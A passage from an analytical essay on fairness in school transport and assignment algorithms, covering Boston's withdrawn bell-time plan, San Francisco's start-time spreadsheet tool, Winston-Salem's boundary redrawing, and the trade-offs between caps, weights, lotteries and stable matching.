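The plan also promised to spread the popular start times evenly across racial groups. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, gives the figures in *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review. Under the existing schedule, a start between 8:00 and 9:00 was the most common only among white pupils, 39 per cent of whom had one. Under the new plan, about 54 per cent of each major racial group would have started in that hour. By this measure, the plan would have closed the gap by improving every group's position, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply. But about 46 per cent of each group would still have started outside the popular hour, and some of those children would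 have lost a start within it.

### Why Boston dropped the plan

The School Committee, the city's school board, unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017. The district then published the new start times, due to take effect the following autumn. WBUR (2017) reported that the start time would change at 105 of the 125 schools. The median change was an hour. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and some families with several children would have had to follow three different bus schedules.

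More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 80 testified against it. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. He wrote in a letter, printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the plan had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The program could have taken that disruption into account. The designers' technical appendix explains how to add a penalty whenever a school's start time differs from its current one. But officials had told the School Committee that other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system", according to Goodman's companion article in The Regulatory Review, *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*.

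The district would also have had to choose the form of the penalty. If it had added up the minutes, moving one school by two hours would have counted the same as moving four schools by half an hour each. Squaring the minutes would have made the single large move count four times as much (14,400 against 3,600). Families have some reason to prefer squaring. A parent can often adjust to a half-hour change, but a school day that starts more than two hours earlier may require a different job or paid childcare.

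The Boston branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, and two local groups raised a different objection. They supported later starts for high schools but opposed the changes for younger children. They argued in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, and so would find it harder to collect a child at 1:15 or pay for care until the evening. Changes spread equally among racial groups would therefore harm families of colour more.

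Suppose, for example, that half the families in each of two groups get a school day that ends at 1:15. A fifth of these families in the first group can't rearrange their work, compared with three-fifths in the second. The plan then causes serious trouble for 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, even though the gap in finishing times is zero. The district lacked the data to check whether something similar would happen in Boston. According to the designers' appendix, the survey couldn't establish whether richer and poorer households needed different times for their younger children, partly because some schools had so few responses.

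The groups also pointed out that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80 per cent of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. QUEST, a parents' organisation, went further in *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, claiming that Black, Latino, white and Asian families would all lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00. It raised a levelling-down objection by asking whether a plan was good just because it shared out hardship fairly. QUEST's claim about lost start times contradicts Goodman's figures.

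Both could be right if QUEST was looking at younger children. The plan moved high schools out of the early slot and some elementary schools into it. A racial group can gain on average if its teenagers gain more than its younger children lose. An analysis by race alone can't show this difference between age groups, just as comparing west with east couldn't show the gap between Ana and Cem and their older schoolmates. Teenagers' sleep may still matter enough to justify the plan, but the district would have had to defend it as a trade-off between age groups.

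### Was it a failure of explanation?

Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who designed the method, replied that the district could turn families' legitimate concerns into new objectives and adjust the weights. They also argued that an objective standard agreed by the community was better than decisions shaped by "the political whims of special interest groups". Bertsimas, who led the team, said in a presentation that the people who favoured the existing times had the most to lose.

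There is some support for this. The team showed a photograph of the protest to Joi Ito, then at the MIT Media Lab. Nearly everyone in it was white, compared with only about 15 per cent of the city's pupils. But the photograph shows who was able and willing to come, and other opponents of the plan may have stayed away. The civil rights groups' opposition also makes it hard to treat the dispute as one between privileged parents and everyone else.

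Ito at first sided with the protesters. He and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts signed a newspaper article that blamed the city's political process for what the algorithm had optimised. He changed his mind about the plan after meeting its designers. Ito argues in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that people would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall if they had understood its aims. He suggests letting residents discuss the priorities in advance and change the weights in a simulation. He also acknowledges that extra constraints could have prevented some extreme cases, such as school days ending at 1:30.

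Goodman agrees that letting residents use a working model might have helped. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, but it asked them about goals in the abstract, and they couldn't see how those goals would affect their own school. She is less confident than Ito that explanation would have been enough. Some families might have found the change unacceptable however well they understood it, and residents who had tried the model might have chosen more stability and less equity. She also suggests phasing in the changes and giving unhappy families a way to challenge the result.

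I find Goodman's reading more convincing, because the parents who objected to a 7:15 start already understood how it would affect them. A simulation could have helped them see why their school's start time had to change, but they would still have needed someone to collect their child at 1:15. Ito's prediction might still be right for people whose own times changed little, but nobody tested it.

Goodman distinguishes several things "equity" could have meant in Boston. The district could distribute the unpopular start times equally, distribute the disruption equally, or take account of some families' greater need for particular times. The district's main figures concerned the distribution of start times, while much of the opposition was about disruption and need. A plan can do well by one of these standards and badly by the others. For example, if one group has had the worst times for decades,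 equalising the times will probably require large changes, so keeping every change small will preserve much of the old inequality.

Boston kept the new bus routes, but by August 2019 it still hadn't made sweeping changes to its start times, Route Fifty reported.

### A model that shares out the disruption

Banerjee and Smilowitz (2018), in *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem*, built a model around the goal that Boston had put aside. Their partner, an American urban school district, wanted to keep start times close to the existing ones and share any changes fairly among schools. The basic version of their model minimises only the number of buses. This number equals the largest number of routes running at the same time, counting the bus's trip to its next route as part of each route.

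They then add fairness. For each school, the model calculates the cost of moving from its current start time to a new one. In the simplest case, this is the number of minutes by which the time changes. The program can minimise

number of buses + φ × largest cost at any school

where φ (phi) sets the importance of the worst-affected school. It can also keep the number of buses fixed and minimise the largest cost. This is the longest-journey rule again, with schools instead of pupils and changes instead of journeys, so it has the same weakness with ties. The researchers therefore go on to leximin.

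They tested the model on ten randomly generated problems based on the district's data, each with 15 schools and 59 bus routes in each direction. In one set of tests, a third of the schools currently started at 8:15, a third at 8:45 and a third at 9:20. With the fewest possible buses, the changes in start time were:

| Objective | Average change (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
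| Fewest buses only | 29.7 | 22.5 |
| Smallest maximum change | 22.6 | 18.3 |
| Leximin | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| Smallest total change | 16.9 | 18.7 |

The first row shows how much needless disruption a program can cause when its objective doesn't include disruption. The other three rows use the same number of buses. Leximin beats the plain maximum on both measures, as expected, since it only improves on solutions that the maximum leaves tied. Minimising the total gives the lowest average but a wider spread, because it leaves more schools untouched and moves a few others further.

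With one spare bus beyond the minimum, the average change under leximin fell from 19.2 to 8.6 minutes, and with four it fell to 3.1. A district willing to give up a small part of its savings may therefore avoid most of the disruption. These were small artificial problems in a compact district, so the trade-off might have been less favourable in Boston, but the result suggests that it was worth exploring there.

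The researchers also asked how much a district could save if it limited how far each school's start time could move. When all the schools started at 8:45, allowing each to move by up to 15 minutes eliminated enough buses to save over $750,000 a year. When start times were already spread out, as in Boston, the district could save much less without large changes.

If a model measures harm only by how many minutes a school's start time changes, it treats the existing times as ideal. A school that has started at 7:30 since 1990 counts as unharmed if it stays there, while moving it to 8:30 counts as 60 minutes of harm. In Boston this would have protected the inequality that the district wanted to remove. Measuring how equally schools share the changes also reveals little about how the changes affect racial groups, though Banerjee and Smilowitz note that the same formulas can be applied to demographic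 groups.

Costs in their model can be asymmetrical, or even negative. A district can assign a cost to keeping a harmful existing time and count a move to a better time as a benefit. In a second set of tests, with 30 schools, the researchers made moves to an earlier time more costly by measuring them in five-minute steps and raising the number of steps to the power 1.25. Starting half an hour earlier then counts about as much as starting 47 minutes later. A district could likewise increase the cost of early finishes at schools where many parents can't leave work, to account for the civil rights groups' objection. To set that cost properly, Boston would first have needed to find out how families at those schools would cope, and it had heard least from those families.

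## Limits, weights and who sets them

A program can combine aims by using weights or limits. A penalty for early finishes, which Boston could have used, is a weight. It determines how much one aim must improve to justify a given loss in another. A cap is a limit that the program may not break, however large the gain elsewhere.

If the authority minimises total travel time plus k times the longest journey, Cem gets a place at North once k is above 0.5. Minimising the total under a 40-minute cap gives the same plan. But if moving Cem added two hours to the total instead of five minutes, a k of 1 would leave Cem at South, while the cap would still require the move.

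A cap does not shorten the journeys below it. Cem–Dia also meets the 40-minute cap, with a total of 100 minutes, so the authority still needs an objective to choose among the permitted plans. It must also make sure the program includes the cap, which Gothenburg failed to do with its eight-kilometre limit.

### What a cap costs

The cost of a cap is the difference it makes to the best achievable value of the objective. For the four pupils:

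| Cap on any journey | Best plan | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes or more | Ana–Ben | 70 |
| 35 to 44 minutes | Ben–Cem | 75 |
| Under 35 minutes | None | – |

Tightening the cap from 45 minutes to 44 adds five minutes to the total. Tightening it further to 35 adds nothing more, so an authority that chose 40 because it is a round number could have promised 35 without increasing the total. A cap of 34 has no solution, because Cem lives 35 minutes from the nearer school. In a large district, the total usually rises in smaller steps. Economists call the increase from tightening a limit by one unit the limit's shadow price, and a designer can estimate it by running the program again with a slightly different limit.

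Limits that nobody thinks of as moral can also lengthen journeys. If North had a third place, Ana, Ben and Cem could all go there, and the total journey time would fall to 60 minutes and the longest journey to 35. Ana and Cem compete only because North has two places, and adding a third may be easier than deciding which of them has the better claim.

### Caps on journeys and caps on increases

A 40-minute cap limits the length of a journey. Authorities also limit how much longer a journey may become when they change the plan. Suppose Ana and Ben attend North now, and the authority promises that no journey will grow by more than half. Ana may then travel at most 7.5 minutes and Ben at most 15. South is 20 minutes from Ana and 30 from Ben, so both stay at North, and Cem keeps the 45-minute journey.

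The authority can keep either promise, but not both. The 40-minute cap requires a place at North for Cem, and the limit on increases requires places there for Ana and Ben. The program can show that no plan meets both limits, but someone has to decide whether to accept Cem's 45-minute journey, let Ana's journey quadruple or add a place at North. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, reports similar conflicts in San Francisco, where combinations of goals for school zones were often impossible to meet together.

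The form of the limit matters as much as its size. If the authority allows up to 15 extra minutes instead of an extra 50 per cent, Ana can move to South and Ben can't, which leads to Ben–Cem. A percentage limit gives the fewest extra minutes to the pupils who live closest. Under the 50 per cent rule, Ana's journey can grow by only 2.5 minutes, while Cem's could grow by 22.5, to more than an hour. In their work on Winston-Salem's boundaries, Guan and colleagues wrote that an absolute limit could protect pupils with long drives, for whom even a moderate percentage increase adds many minutes. But their model had only a relative limit, which let any pupil's drive double.

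### Does the existing plan deserve protection?

A limit on increases gives moral weight to whatever plan is already in force. Suppose that Ben and Cem had been at North from the start. A 50 per cent limit would then let the authority move Cem to South, because 45 minutes is less than one and a half times 35. A program that minimised the total would make that change and give Ana the place. If the authority regretted the change the next year, it could not move Ana back under the same limit, even though the children, schools and distances were the same and only the starting plan had changed.

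The disruption that led Boston to withdraw its new start times is a good reason to give the starting point some weight. If Ana loses a place at North, Ana's family, unlike Cem's, has to undo plans it made in good faith.

But Cem's family has also had to arrange its life around the existing plan, and on worse terms. A limit on increases can preserve an old unfairness, just as a penalty for changing start times would have done in Boston. The argument from disruption is also weaker for children who haven't started school, since a four-year-old on Ana's street has no school journey that could get longer. But a boundary model usually compares a new assignment with the school currently assigned to the home address, so the limit protects everyone who will ever live on that street. Some parents will reply that they paid more for a house because of its school. That may justify notice or a slow transition,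 but it is hard to see why it should give their street a permanent claim to a public school.

Phasing in a new plan fits the argument from disruption better. Pupils who already attend a school can finish there, while new entrants follow the new map. This takes years to take full effect and may send siblings to different schools, but it protects current pupils, who are the ones a sudden change would disrupt.

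### Plans that a weighted sum misses

Weights never leave the authority without a plan as long as the fixed limits allow one. Their drawback is that some reasonable compromises can't win at any weight. Four of the high-school maps that Guan and colleagues computed for Winston-Salem show how this happens:

| What the program aimed for | Average drive (miles) | Segregation index |
|---|---|---|
| Short drives | 3.75 | 0.53 |
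| Keeping classmates together | 3.89 | 0.47 |
| Four aims at once | 3.94 | 0.41 |
| Social mix | 4.12 | 0.36 |

The index is

½ × Σ abs(school's share of the district's poorer pupils − school's share of its other pupils)

with the sum running over all schools. Each map in the table has a shorter average drive than the one below it and more segregation, so all four lie on the trade-off curve for this small set.

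Suppose someone chooses among these maps by minimising average drive + k × index. The classmates map beats the short-drives map only if k is above about 2.3, and beats the four-aims map only if k is below about 0.8, so no value of k selects it. As k rises, the choice changes from the short-drives map to the four-aims map at about 1.6, and then to the fourth map at 3.6. A district that preferred the classmates map could get it by capping the average drive at 3.9 miles and choosing the map with the lowest index within that cap.

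If a mile is always worth the same amount of integration, a defender of weights can justify rejecting the second map. Compared with the third map, it saves 0.05 miles per pupil and raises the index by 0.06. The first map saves another 0.14 miles for the same rise in the index, so anyone who prefers the second map to the third should prefer the first even more. But someone who thinks segregation becomes much worse above 0.5 would reasonably stop at the second map. A designer can find every map on the curve by tightening a cap step by step, whereas a weighted sum can miss some because it applies one exchange rate to the whole curve.

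Caps may also be easier to discuss. Jeloudar and her co-authors report that San Francisco's officials understood trade-offs much better as thresholds to tighten or loosen than as weights to tune.

### Travel limits and racial balance

In the United States, the debate over limits on school journeys grew out of desegregation. In *Swann v. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Board of Education* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld an order to bus pupils across a North Carolina school district so that Black and white children would attend school together. The Court accepted that parents could validly object to travel "so great as to either risk the health of the children" or significantly interfere with their education. It didn't set a limit in minutes, and said the limit would depend above all on the children's age. In Charlotte, elementary pupils' trips were to take no more than 35 minutes.

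The Court's test limits journeys according to the harm they do, so a parent who objects has to show that the journey is harmful, not just that the old school was closer.

Researchers were already writing programs for the problem in 1968, when Clarke and Surkis looked for an assignment that gave each school a desired ethnic composition within a limit on travel time. Bertsimas and Delarue describe two programs from 1973, one by Franklin and Koenigsberg and one by Liggett, that assigned census blocks to schools. These programs minimised distance, or squared distance to keep the zones compact, subject to limits on capacity and racial balance.

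In its simplest form, such a program chooses x, the number of pupils to send from each block to each school, and minimises

Σ distance × x

Suppose 30 per cent of the district's pupils are Black and the court allows a margin of 10 percentage points. Each school must then satisfy

0.2 × all its pupils ≤ its Black pupils ≤ 0.4 × all its pupils

Every quantity here is a weighted sum of the x's, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard methods solve efficiently.

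The same idea works for the four pupils. If each school has to take one child from the west and one from the east, the lowest total is 75 minutes, with Ben and Cem at North. Balance adds five minutes to the total, but Ana travels 15 minutes more than under Ana–Ben. The objective doesn't require the groups to share the extra travel. Guan and colleagues note that Black families largely carried the burden of busing. A program that minimised total distance would have needed another constraint to guard against this, such as a limit on the difference between the groups' average journeys.

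### Redrawing boundaries in 98 districts

After the Supreme Court restricted the use of individual pupils' race in school assignment in 2007, redrawing attendance boundaries became a more attractive way to integrate schools. Gillani, Beeferman and colleagues simulated new boundaries in 98 large districts, whose elementary schools together serve more than 3 million pupils, in *Redrawing attendance boundaries to promote racial and ethnic diversity in elementary schools* (2023).

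The 1973 programs required racial balance and made journeys as short as possible within that requirement. The later model reverses this by minimising segregation between white pupils and all others within a limit on travel. The reversal suits the change in circumstances, because a district under a court order has to integrate and can only look for the least burdensome way, whereas a district that acts voluntarily needs parents to accept the result. But it also means that the district can integrate its schools only as far as the limits allow.

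The program reassigns census blocks under three main constraints:

- No family's estimated driving time may grow by more than 50 per cent.
- No school may grow by more than 15 per cent.
- A block that connects to its school without crossing another school's zone must still do so afterwards. This is called contiguity.

The first two numbers came from an online survey of 250 parents of public-school pupils. It asked how many extra minutes of travel they would accept for their child in return for a given increase in the diversity of classmates. The median answer was about 60 per cent more travel time, or six extra minutes on a typical ten-minute journey. The researchers chose 50 per cent to be cautious.

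The survey is weaker support for the 50 per cent limit than it may seem. Half the parents named an increase at or below the median, so some probably wanted a limit below 50 per cent. They were also thinking of a specific gain in diversity, but the program can lengthen a child's journey by half even if the child's classmates become no more diverse. The respondents were whiter, richer and more suburban than public-school families nationally, and Gillani and colleagues warn that some may have given the answer they thought sounded best.

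With these limits, segregation fell by 14 per cent in the median district. The measure was the variance ratio index, which compares the share of white pupils in the average white pupil's school with the share in the average other pupil's school. On the index used in Winston-Salem, the fall was 12 per cent. About a fifth of the pupils would have to change schools, but their average journey would become slightly shorter. Some existing boundaries apparently send children farther than necessary and also separate them by race.

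The researchers then loosened the limits. The table gives the median results:

| Largest increase in driving time | Contiguity required | Fall in segregation | Pupils who change school | Their travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 14% | About 20% | Slightly shorter |
| 100% | Yes | Nearly 20% | Nearly 30% | Slightly longer |
| 50% | No | 35% | Nearly 45% | Half a minute longer |
| 200% | No | Over 50% | Over 70% | Nearly 3 minutes longer |

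In these simulations, requiring contiguous zones limited integration far more than the travel limit did, although public arguments about integration have often focused on long bus rides. Doubling the permitted increase in driving time raised integration by about six percentage points, while dropping contiguity raised it by 21. Contiguity is only a proxy for keeping communities together, and American states don't legally require it for school zones. If it were dropped, though, more than twice as many children would have to change schools.

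These estimates assume that families would follow the maps. When the researchers assumed that some reassigned families would leave for specialised or charter schools, at rates based on existing patterns, the median fall in segregation shrank from 14 to about 10 per cent. Guan, Gillani and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Stochastic Optimization for School Desegregation Policymaking*, built predictions of such choices into a model of Winston-Salem's elementary schools. The model's assignments were expected to reduce segregation by income and education by 23 per cent, but they moved more pupils than those from models with simpler assumptions about choice. The researchers think the additional moves were probably needed to offset the families who would opt out, which would mean that some children had to change schools because others were likely to avoid doing so.

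### Weights from a survey

For the full redrawing of Winston-Salem's boundaries, Guan and colleagues asked residents to help set the weights. More than 8,400 people answered a 2024 survey that asked them, among other things, to rank six factors by their importance in deciding which school a child should attend. The most common first choice was the school's academic performance grade, and special programmes also ranked high in many schools.

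The team used neither. It reasoned that the district can improve a school or move a programme, and a map built around current grades would treat those grades as permanent. This is a good reason, but the model therefore left out what residents cared about most. The survey-based weights covered only a school close to home, a diverse school, and moving up with the same classmates.

For each school, an aim's weight was the share of respondents connected with the school who ranked that aim first of the three. If 60 per cent put closeness first, 30 per cent classmates and 10 per cent diversity, the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. More than half the responses came from white people, although only about a third of the district's pupils are white, so the team adjusted the shares to match the racial mix of each school's pupils. If half of a school's pupils were Black but only 30 per cent of its respondents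 were, the Black respondents' answers counted for half.

The share of people who ranked a goal first doesn't measure how much of another goal they would give up for it. Someone who slightly prefers a nearby school to a diverse one counts the same as someone who would refuse to drive another mile for any amount of diversity. The survey also had no question about how many miles a given improvement in social mix was worth.

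The researchers therefore had to set the scale themselves. They ran the program for each aim separately to see how much each measure could change, then divided each measure by its typical change. The high-school run for short drives saved 0.28 miles per pupil, and the run for social mix lowered the segregation index by 0.05. Equal weights would then treat those two improvements as roughly equal in value, though the actual calculation uses changes at individual schools. This sensibly keeps one aim from dominating the others, but the exchange rate depends on what is achievable in this district. If a new road made larger savings possible, each mile saved would count for less, even if residents' priorities had not changed.

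The model's measure of travel also leaves out some of what residents might want to weigh, because its ratio for each school compares only total travel before and after the change. Suppose two pupils at a school used to drive 2 and 6 miles, and both now drive 4. The ratio is 8/8, or 1, as if nothing had changed, although one pupil's drive has doubled. The published results give average drives, so they don't show how many pupils are in this position. The team did check whether longer drives fell more heavily on any racial or income group and found no such pattern.

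The survey weights made almost no difference. Compared with equal weights, they changed the average drive by no more than about 0.01 miles at any school level, and the segregation index was the same to two decimal places. Schools whose respondents cared more about an aim did not reliably do better on it. One likely reason is that the people who most wanted integration were often connected with schools in the city centre, where most of the neighbouring schools also had many poor pupils. The limits on travel and the shape of zones left the program few ways to make those schools more integrated.

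The caps may therefore have mattered more than the weights, and the researchers chose the caps in discussions with the district. After seeing early results, a member of the district's team asked whether the program could avoid splitting up more groups of classmates, and this became a constraint. A steering committee of school board members and community leaders then decided which three maps the public would see. One was close to the map that aimed only for social mix. The other two pursued all the aims, one with a looser travel limit than the other. More than 4,000 people commented in the first few weeks, after the committee had narrowed the choice to these three maps.

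### San Francisco's start times

San Francisco officials could explore possible schedules before they had to decide what mattered most. A 2019 California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30. At the time, San Francisco's schools started at up to 18 different times. In December 2020 the district's chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue, who had helped design Boston's rejected start times, according to UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches.

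Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin changed their method for San Francisco. In Boston, computing one schedule had taken about 30 minutes. A simpler estimate of bus costs reduced this to tens of seconds. The researchers now aimed to find thousands of schedules that were good enough and wouldn't greatly increase bus costs, rather than the single best one. They put these schedules into a spreadsheet where officials could tick the conditions they wanted and see the best schedules that met them.

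This let the officials find out what they wanted as they went along. An official could add a condition, see that it would make buses cost much more, and drop it without waiting for a researcher. The team's paper, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, argues that reducing the dependence between officials and researchers is the key to the method. Letting the two sides work separately helps more than making either one faster while each still has to wait for the other.

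By April 2021 the district had chosen three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The law ruled out 7:50 for middle and high schools. The schedule also gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same finishing time, so their teachers could train together. It took effect that August at all 133 schools, a year before the state's deadline, and saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport.

The district had some advantages over Boston. The law required a change, so the district could not keep the old times at every school. Online teaching that year had already disrupted families' routines. We can't tell how much of the success came from the spreadsheet, but the savings and the speed of the decision show that officials could use it to reach a workable schedule.

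Families had less influence. The district surveyed parents and staff in the spring of 2022, after most of a school year with the new times, and included only elementary schools and those that combine elementary and middle grades (SFUSD, 2022). The survey left out families whose children attended only high school, although teenagers' sleep was the reason for the law.

*New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the professional association INFORMS, describes a survey of nearly 28,000 families and staff in which a majority approved of the changes. But Shrey Patel's *Surprise?* (2023), a student poster on the results, counts 6,304 responses. The larger figure may be the number of people who received the survey, in which case fewer than one in four replied. The response rate was below 10 per cent at some schools and almost 50 per cent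 at others.

Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, a little above neutral. It was 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents and 2.98 among African Americans. Adjusting for the racial mix of the district raised the overall average by 0.02, so uneven response by race doesn't explain the result. The adjustment can't show whether people who didn't respond felt the same as respondents of the same race.

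Scores differed most by which start time people got. Parents who got their first choice gave an average score of 4.09, those who got their second 2.73 and those who got their third 1.84. If people had judged the schedule mainly by how fairly the district chose it, their own start time should have mattered much less. But the survey measured satisfaction with the times, and people can dislike a result and still accept it as fair.

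### Does participation make the weights legitimate?

How much farther children should travel to make schools more mixed is a question of values, so there is a strong case for asking the people affected. They also know things that designers don't, such as which parents can't collect a child at 1:15. If a district consults nobody, the designers choose the weights themselves.

Uneven response weakens this case but does not defeat it. Adjustments like Winston-Salem's can restore each group's share of the total, but they do so by giving a few people's answers more weight. If half of a school's pupils are Black and 3 of its 50 respondents are, the adjustment multiplies the weight of those three responses by more than eight. Those three may be the parents with the most free time or the best English. The Winston-Salem team also lacked income figures, so it adjusted for race instead, although the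 project was mainly about income. A district can reduce the problem by seeking out families who don't reply, which costs more than reweighting but brings in new information.

A more serious difficulty is who chooses the options. In Winston-Salem, residents influenced weights that hardly affected the maps, while the team and the district set the limits that did. In San Francisco, officials could explore thousands of schedules, but parents could comment on only one. Staff working on the city's school zones likewise reduced 242 computed maps to 25 candidates. Somebody has to narrow the options, since few parents have time to compare 242 maps, and some options are impractical for reasons that a program can't detect. But a group that chooses the options can often choose the outcome, and it can also abandon them all. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after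 years of work on other plans, the city announced that it would largely return to neighbourhood schools.

Openness can limit this power. Gillani and colleagues put their alternative maps on a public website, and the Winston-Salem team released its code. A district could go further by publishing how much each cap reduces integration, which options it rejected, and why. Residents who learned that requiring contiguous zones reduced integration more than the travel limit did might still want contiguous zones, but they could focus their debate on the constraint that mattered more.

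Even if every family in Fay's district voted, a thousand of them could set a weight that gave Fay a 90-minute journey to save themselves a minute each. The vote would show what most people want, which isn't a reason that Fay has to accept. Votes are better suited to choosing among plans that treat everyone tolerably than to deciding what is tolerable. The test in *Swann* is a better model for that decision, because it depends on whether a journey harms the child who makes it. Someone must still translate the test into a cap in minutes, and the evidence on bus rides doesn't establish an exact figure. But a district that sets the cap this way has to give Fay a reason that concerns Fay's own journey, and it can change the figure when better evidence appears.

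## When families' rankings stand in for good outcomes

An authority that sets caps or weights has to decide how bad a long journey is. It can leave more of that judgement to families by asking them to rank the schools and counting an assignment as successful if children get schools near the top of their lists. A family that minds travelling can put nearby schools first, and one that cares more about a language programme can rank schools that offer it higher.

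### Counting ranks

Let rᵢ be the position on pupil i's list of the school that the pupil gets, and n the number of pupils. An authority can then calculate

- the first-choice share, which is the number of pupils with rᵢ = 1, divided by n
- the average rank, (1/n) × Σ rᵢ
- the worst rank, max rᵢ.

The average rank and the worst rank can conflict, as average and worst journeys do. Suppose one plan gives three pupils their first choice and a fourth pupil their fifth, while another gives three pupils their second choice and the fourth their third. The first plan has the better average rank (2 against 2.25) and gives 75 per cent of pupils their first choice, while the second gives none of them theirs. But the worst rank is fifth under the first plan and only third under the second.

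Ranks also leave out how much a family prefers one school to another. If the four pupils care only about travel time, Ana, Ben and Cem rank North first and Dia ranks South first. The plans Ana–Ben, Ben–Cem and Ana–Cem each give three pupils their first choice and one pupil their second, so they tie on all three measures. But their total journeys are 70, 75 and 80 minutes, and only Ana–Ben includes a 45-minute journey.

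Average rank is hard to interpret when some lists are much longer than others. In San Francisco in 2018–19, white kindergarten applicants listed 15.9 programmes on average and African American applicants listed 3.4 (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2022, *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, preliminary draft). A child who gets the twelfth school on a long list worsens the average, but a child who gets neither school on a list of two has no rank and is left out of the average unless the district decides how to count such cases. The group with shorter lists can therefore look better served than it is.

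### One lottery or one at each school

Deferred acceptance needs an order of priority at each school, but many pupils have equal priority. The authority can break these ties by giving each pupil one lottery number that applies at every school, or by holding a separate draw at each school.

Suppose North, South and a third school, East, each have one place left, and Ana, Ben and Dia have equal priority. Ana and Ben both rank North first, South second and East third. Dia ranks South first, East second and North third. Ana and Ben compete for North, and the loser then competes with Dia for South. If Dia wins, two pupils get their first choice and one gets a third choice. If Dia loses, one pupil gets a first choice and two get their second.

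With separate draws, the pupil who lost at North has an even chance against Dia. With a single lottery, that pupil's number is already known to be worse than another pupil's, so the chance of beating Dia is only one in three.

| | Single lottery | Separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected first-choice share | 56% | 50% |
| Average rank | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Chance that somebody gets a third choice | 67% | 50% |

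The single lottery produces more first choices and more third choices, because a child with a bad number has it at every school.

Amsterdam has used both methods for its secondary schools. De Haan, Gautier and colleagues compared them in *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (2015), using the preferences of pupils in the city. A single lottery gave more pupils their first choice, but separate lotteries gave more pupils a school in their top two, top three, and so on.

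Separate lotteries can also leave two pupils wanting to swap. Suppose Dia now ranks North second. In North's draw Dia comes first, Ben second and Ana third, while in South's draw Ana comes first. Ben takes Ana's place at North, Ana takes Dia's place at South, and Dia takes Ben's place at North, so Ben ends up at East. Ana and Dia each prefer the other's school. This can't happen with a single lottery, because it would have to put Dia ahead of Ana and Ana ahead of Dia.

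Amsterdam's schools held separate lotteries in 2015. Parents who wanted to swap places went to court and lost, and the schools changed to a single lottery the following year. If Ana and Dia swapped, Ben would still be at East, but he could reasonably object to Ana getting a place at North because he came ahead of her in North's draw. Routine swaps would also give families a reason to list popular schools they didn't want, so that they had a place to trade.

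### Respected priorities or shorter journeys

After such a swap, Ben and North would be a blocking pair. A pupil and a school form a blocking pair when the pupil prefers that school to the assigned one, and the school either has a free place or has admitted somebody with lower priority. Deferred acceptance leaves no blocking pairs, so nobody has a justified complaint about priority. Economists call such an assignment stable.

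Insisting on stability leaves little room to shorten journeys. Bertsimas and Gao (2025), in *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?*, cite an experiment with more than 16,000 pupils in which transport costs differed by at most 0.13 per cent among all the stable assignments. They therefore tested how far travel would fall if a program could create some blocking pairs. They used 16,255 synthetic pupils, based on data from Boston. Each pupil listed two to nine of the 92 schools, making 95,076 pairs of a pupil and a listed school. Deferred acceptance placed 15,466 pupils, at an average distance of 3.21 miles.

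In the main test, the program cut average travel by 5 per cent when 0.7 per cent of those pairs were blocking pairs, and by 10 per cent when 3 per cent were. With 5 per cent blocking pairs, the reduction ranged from 3 to 20 per cent across 15 versions of the problem with different assumptions about preferences. It was smallest when families gave distance a lot of weight, because their lists then contained mostly nearby schools. Real families usually prefer nearby schools, so the best-case reduction of more than 20 per cent that Bertsimas and Gao advertise is probably too optimistic.

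The percentages may also make justified complaints seem rarer than they are. Three per cent of 95,076 is about 2,850 blocking pairs. One pupil can belong to several pairs, but if each pair involved a different pupil, more than one pupil in six would have a justified complaint. In return, the average journey would be about a third of a mile shorter.

The seriousness of a complaint depends on why the pupil had priority. A pupil who loses a place to somebody with a worse lottery number has been denied the result of a fair draw, but had no greater need for the place. A pupil who had priority because no other school was near home loses the protection that the priority was meant to give. The program counts each case as one blocking pair. An authority could let the program override only lottery numbers, but it would then be more honest to announce that distance breaks ties.

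### What families know

The best argument for rankings is that families know things an authority can't easily measure, such as who can collect the child or which school would suit a shy six-year-old. Their lists also reflect how they weigh travel against other things. Allman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the lists that San Francisco families submitted from 2014 to 2018. With distance in miles, its estimates imply that a typical family found a language programme in its home language 2.1 miles away about as attractive as an otherwise identical programme in another language one mile away. Winston-Salem's survey provided no such estimate of how families trade distance against other features.

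Districts have a practical reason to care about ranks too. In *School Choice and Segregation*, Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026) found that an offer from their first-choice school made kindergarten applicants in Oakland, California, more likely to stay in the district's schools.

A family's ranking records what it chose under its circumstances. In the San Francisco model, distance put off families from neighbourhoods with low test scores slightly more than others. These families may value closeness more, or they may not have a car, and their rankings would look the same either way. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) quotes a parent without a car. A district counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill, but the parent couldn't imagine getting a kindergartner with special needs up there in the rain.

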